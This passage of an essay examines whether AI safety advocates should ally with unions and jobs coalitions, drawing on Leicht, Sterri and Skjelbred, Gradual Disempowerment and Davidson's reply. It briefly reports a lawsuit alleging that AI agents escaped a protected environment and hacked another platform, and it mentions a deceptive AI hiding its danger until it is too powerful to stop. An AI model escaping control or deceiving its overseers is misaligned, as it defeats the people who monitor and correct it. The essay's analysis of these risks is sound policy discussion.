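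Leicht's alternative is narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organization that made progress by working on laws against sexual images of children. He thought similar groups could form around artists and copyright, or around work. They could help on particular bills without tying the whole field to one program.

A narrow alliance formed around a November 2026 lawsuit without needing the jobs issue. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and an education fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. They allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice.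 The complaint is about loss of control, usually the hardest danger to build an alliance around. But a lawsuit needs only a few plaintiffs, so this one is weak evidence of what could pass Congress.

A wider alliance would have to agree on a common aim. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little to connect Hollywood writers striking over AI, towns fighting data centers and researchers writing about superintelligence. One interviewee thought regular meetings might produce a shared goal, but many others were skeptical.

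### Unrest over automation as a route to a ban

In *Automation and its Discontents* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2025), Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that safety advocates might do better to let AI harm workers, whereas most people who want a jobs coalition hope to ease that harm. They build on an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that humanity may need a lasting ban on advanced AI research. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that preventing small accidents could make a ban less likely because the public would never see the danger. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents would persuade people. A company can dismiss a small accident as a fault it has fixed, while a huge one might come too late. A deceptive system might cause no accidents at all until it was too powerful to stop.

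Job losses are harder to dismiss. In one scenario, AI replaces workers faster than they can retrain, and some stop trying because they expect AI to take the next job too. Unions organize across borders, and small businesses facing ruin may join them. Governments then agree to freeze AI at a level that does not threaten employment, which incidentally prevents anyone from building a system that threatens humanity.

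The scenario depends on fast automation. If automation is slow, new jobs appear, governments calm discontent with small concessions, and people blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore say that advocates might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labor protections, taxes on AI and a basic income. Advocates who did this would be opposing bills that unions support. Sterri and Skjelbred hope for an eventual alliance with labor, but their argument is a poor reason to join a jobs coalition now.

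They concede that the strategy is "ethically dubious," though less so than allowing accidents, because most people accept that firms may replace workers with machines. They also admit that mass unemployment could make a catastrophe more likely. It could leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power and increase the chance of war. Workers are unlikely to trust organizers who did nothing to protect their jobs. Some safety advocates would have to speed up automation while others recruited the workers it displaced. The plan would also fail if the public found out about it, and it has already been published in a journal.

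The most damaging objection to joining a jobs coalition is that mass job losses may come after AI becomes dangerous. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will pay for more powerful models only if earlier ones make money, so widespread automation should come first. Events in 2026 did not follow that order closely, since OpenAI's models learned to break into hardened simulated networks while American unemployment was about 4%. Those models are not an existential threat, but they show that dangerous abilities can arrive well before a labor revolt.

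Unrest might also lead to a ban that covers only the deployment of AI. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht said that 10% unemployment would certainly bring a pause on deployment, but he was not sure it would bring one on development. Voters would object that AI systems were suddenly everywhere, and politicians would stop the rollout. Laboratories could still build stronger models and use them internally, where theft or loss of control could occur. Sterri and Skjelbred, who advocate a worker revolt, warn against a ban limited to deployment because investors could fund research while they waited for it to end, and companies would then release much more powerful systems all at once. If Leicht is right about voters, the revolt they advocate would lead to the kind of ban they warn against.

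### Why people who are not needed may lose power

The most ambitious case for a jobs coalition is that the fear of losing work and the fear of losing control are fundamentally the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power and AI abilities never leapt suddenly. The argument has six steps.

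The argument begins with the observation that economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to. They do so partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, so companies need people as customers and staff. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

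In the third step, AI does the work better or more cheaply than people, and both kinds of influence weaken. A strike does not threaten an employer who can replace the strikers with software. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or prosperous. Political scientists have described something similar in "rentier states," which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

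Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gets $85 of every $100 in revenue from households and $15 from companies. A policy that cut household incomes by a fifth would cost it about $17. If automation changed the split to $10 from households and $90 from AI companies, the same policy would cost it $2. Officials might still reject the policy out of concern for voters, but they would have much less budgetary reason to do so.

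The fourth step is that AI could act on harmful incentives more effectively than people do, for instance by designing entertainment that exploits psychological weaknesses. The fifth is that losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying and persuasion, which lets them automate more, and any company or country that holds back falls behind its rivals. The last step is an existential catastrophe, reached through a long series of ordinary business choices, in which people permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence decisions, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

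If this is right, a union that defends its members' bargaining power is also defending human control, and safety groups would have a sincere reason to work with it. But this reasoning doesn't support every jobs policy. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can shift the problem to the state. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a government that hardly depends on them. They favor measures that keep people involved, including human oversight of critical decisions and taxes that subsidize human work in important sectors. But they expect limits on AI's influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps," because the reward for evading them would keep growing.

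The researcher Tom Davidson disagreed in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that wages are not the only source of economic power, because people also own companies and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%. Davidson expected wealth to become extremely concentrated but doubted that *everyone* would lose power, since the few people running the leading countries and AI companies could see the danger and make a deal. He guessed that if researchers solved the technical problem of aligning AI, the disempowerment of all humans would be ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thought much of the work could wait, because people can study a slow process as it unfolds.

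Kulveit answered in *Also very rough response* that property and taxes both depend on a state willing to enforce them, so the state would matter more once wages were gone. A colleague replying on Kulveit's behalf said that people who lose their savings can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Kulveit also compared future leaders to the British monarch, in whose name officials collect taxes that the monarch can't spend. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power peacefully, and that Charles I was beheaded.

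Most of this dispute matters little to a labor union, because Davidson and Kulveit both expect ordinary workers to lose economic leverage and disagree about whether the elite will too. It matters more to safety groups, because the argument about economic leverage covers only one route to catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if every AI system did what its operators asked, so testing models before release would hardly help. The timing is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

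### Party labels, honesty and recession

A jobs coalition formed in late 2026 would look Democratic because its best-organized members are unions and Democrats wrote the bills that would spend money on displaced workers. Safety bills are already short of Republican sponsors. A reader who replied to Transformer's article argued that a purely left-wing movement would not persuade a right-wing administration, but that conservatives might be horrified by the prospect of living on government payments with no way to get ahead through hard work. Senator Josh Hawley already works on both AI safety and jobs, but the repeal of the clean energy credits shows that party loyalty can outweigh local interests.

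Organizing can also make existing public support less persuasive. Leicht thinks 99 senators voted against a ban on state AI laws partly because they believed the opposition was spontaneous. He wrote that administration officials were already watching how safety donors funded advocacy, and that if donors built a popular movement, officials could dismiss genuine complaints along with the sponsored ones.

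Leading with jobs could look insincere for the same reason. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that this risk was his main concern and that everyday issues were "side roads" toward it. A laid-off worker might reasonably resent being treated as a means to that end. A safety group can address this by telling a union openly that it fears extinction, asking what the union fears, and looking for a measure that helps with both. It has little reason to hide its views, because headlines about extinction did not reliably reduce people's concern about present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

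Openness would not prevent a split over a recession. Leicht expects that an indefinite halt to AI development would crash the stock market and derail the economy, and he thinks no government would allow this. Members who believe extinction is likely would accept a recession to prevent it, but those who joined to protect their paychecks would have every reason to leave. Construction workers on data center projects would be among the first to lose their jobs.

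Even a milder slowdown could divide the allies. Leicht can imagine a coordinated agreement in which companies move some computing power from training new models to running existing ones. This might avoid a crash and would give safety researchers more time, but it would also put more AI into workplaces sooner. Workers afraid of automation want companies to use less AI, and safety groups want them to develop it more slowly. A moratorium on data centers could hinder both use and development, which may be why it is easier to organize around than a more precise policy.

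### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The Molotov cocktail thrown at Altman's house in April 2026 gave both sides of the dispute over widening the movement new arguments. Police arrested the suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a list of AI executives' names and home addresses in his backpack. Within 48 hours they also arrested two people over shots fired at the house. Those two reportedly had no connection to him, and police released them while the investigation continued.

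Many people online cheered the attack. Transformer compared the reaction to the popularity of Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of a health insurance company in 2024, and treated it as another reason to organize. Unions have long given anger an outlet, since members can act on it within rules by striking or voting on a contract.

Leicht had argued the opposite in an essay seven months earlier, warning that opponents would blame every safety group for a movement's worst moments, especially when the groups shared donors. Research on protest suggests that radicals can make moderates look reasonable, but only if the public can tell them apart. A group may quickly feel the need to separate itself, as the Center for AI Safety did when it parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was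 to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies down.

The case is weak evidence about a jobs coalition. The suspect had written about extinction, not layoffs, so adding unions to the movement would not obviously have made him more dangerous. He may also be unrepresentative of any movement, since new details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The cheering matters more because a coalition that recruited people through anger at billionaires would attract some who approved of the attack, and its leaders would have to be ready to turn them away.

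### If the jobs measures pass and testing does not

Suppose safety groups and unions back one large bill in 2027. It contains Kelly's trust fund for workers, Wyden's longer unemployment benefits, the Warner–Hawley rule on reporting layoffs, and a requirement to test advanced models before release. To win the last few votes, negotiators drop the testing requirement, and the rest becomes law, leaving the laboratories with no new federal safety requirements.

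Advocates who think like McCoy would probably call this progress. The coalition would have won something, its members would have learned to work together, and Congress would have accepted that AI companies owe the public something. Their judgment would depend on whether the unions came back to fight for testing the following year.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives only partial support to the law. They want better measurements of how much human work AI is replacing, and the quarterly reports would supply some. They would also welcome a tax on AI revenue if it paid for training and hiring. Longer benefits would keep people solvent, but if they replaced wages for good, people would become more dependent on the state. Davidson might value the law for spreading income more widely, although it would not address the dangers he considers more urgent.

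By Sterri and Skjelbred's reasoning, the law would be a setback because it would calm the anger they hope to use. Leicht might like it for the same reason. He wants to ease the transition for workers to keep the political backlash under control, and fewer angry voters would mean less pressure for a crude ban on deployment. But he would count the law as labor policy and look for safety rules elsewhere.

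People who mainly fear engineered diseases or an uncontrollable system would see almost no progress. Those who expect such a catastrophe within a few years would be worse off, because the campaign would have taken time they could have spent on a narrower bill. Those who expect it decades from now could treat the law as a first step, unless Congress stopped there.

Whether the safety groups were right to join depends on how firmly their allies would have held out for testing. The table uses invented numbers to compare two kinds of coalition. It assumes that safety groups working alone would have a 20% chance of getting a testing law by 2030. If the whole bill fails, the chance stays at 20%. If only the jobs measures pass, it falls to 10%, because lawmakers would turn to other subjects.

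| | Allies insist on testing | Allies settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bill passes | 30% | 5% |
| Only the jobs measures pass | 40% | 70% |
| Nothing passes | 30% | 25% |
| Overall chance of a testing law | 40% | 17% |

In the first column, the overall chance is 30% plus a tenth of 40% plus a fifth of 30%, or 40%, which is twice the chance if safety advocates work alone. The same sum for the second column gives 17%, slightly worse than working alone. The bill is the same in both columns, which differ in what the allies do when someone offers them half of it.

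Safety groups could try to find out in advance by asking unions to promise to oppose any version without testing. Few union leaders could make that promise, because it might mean telling their members to give up a year of unemployment benefits.
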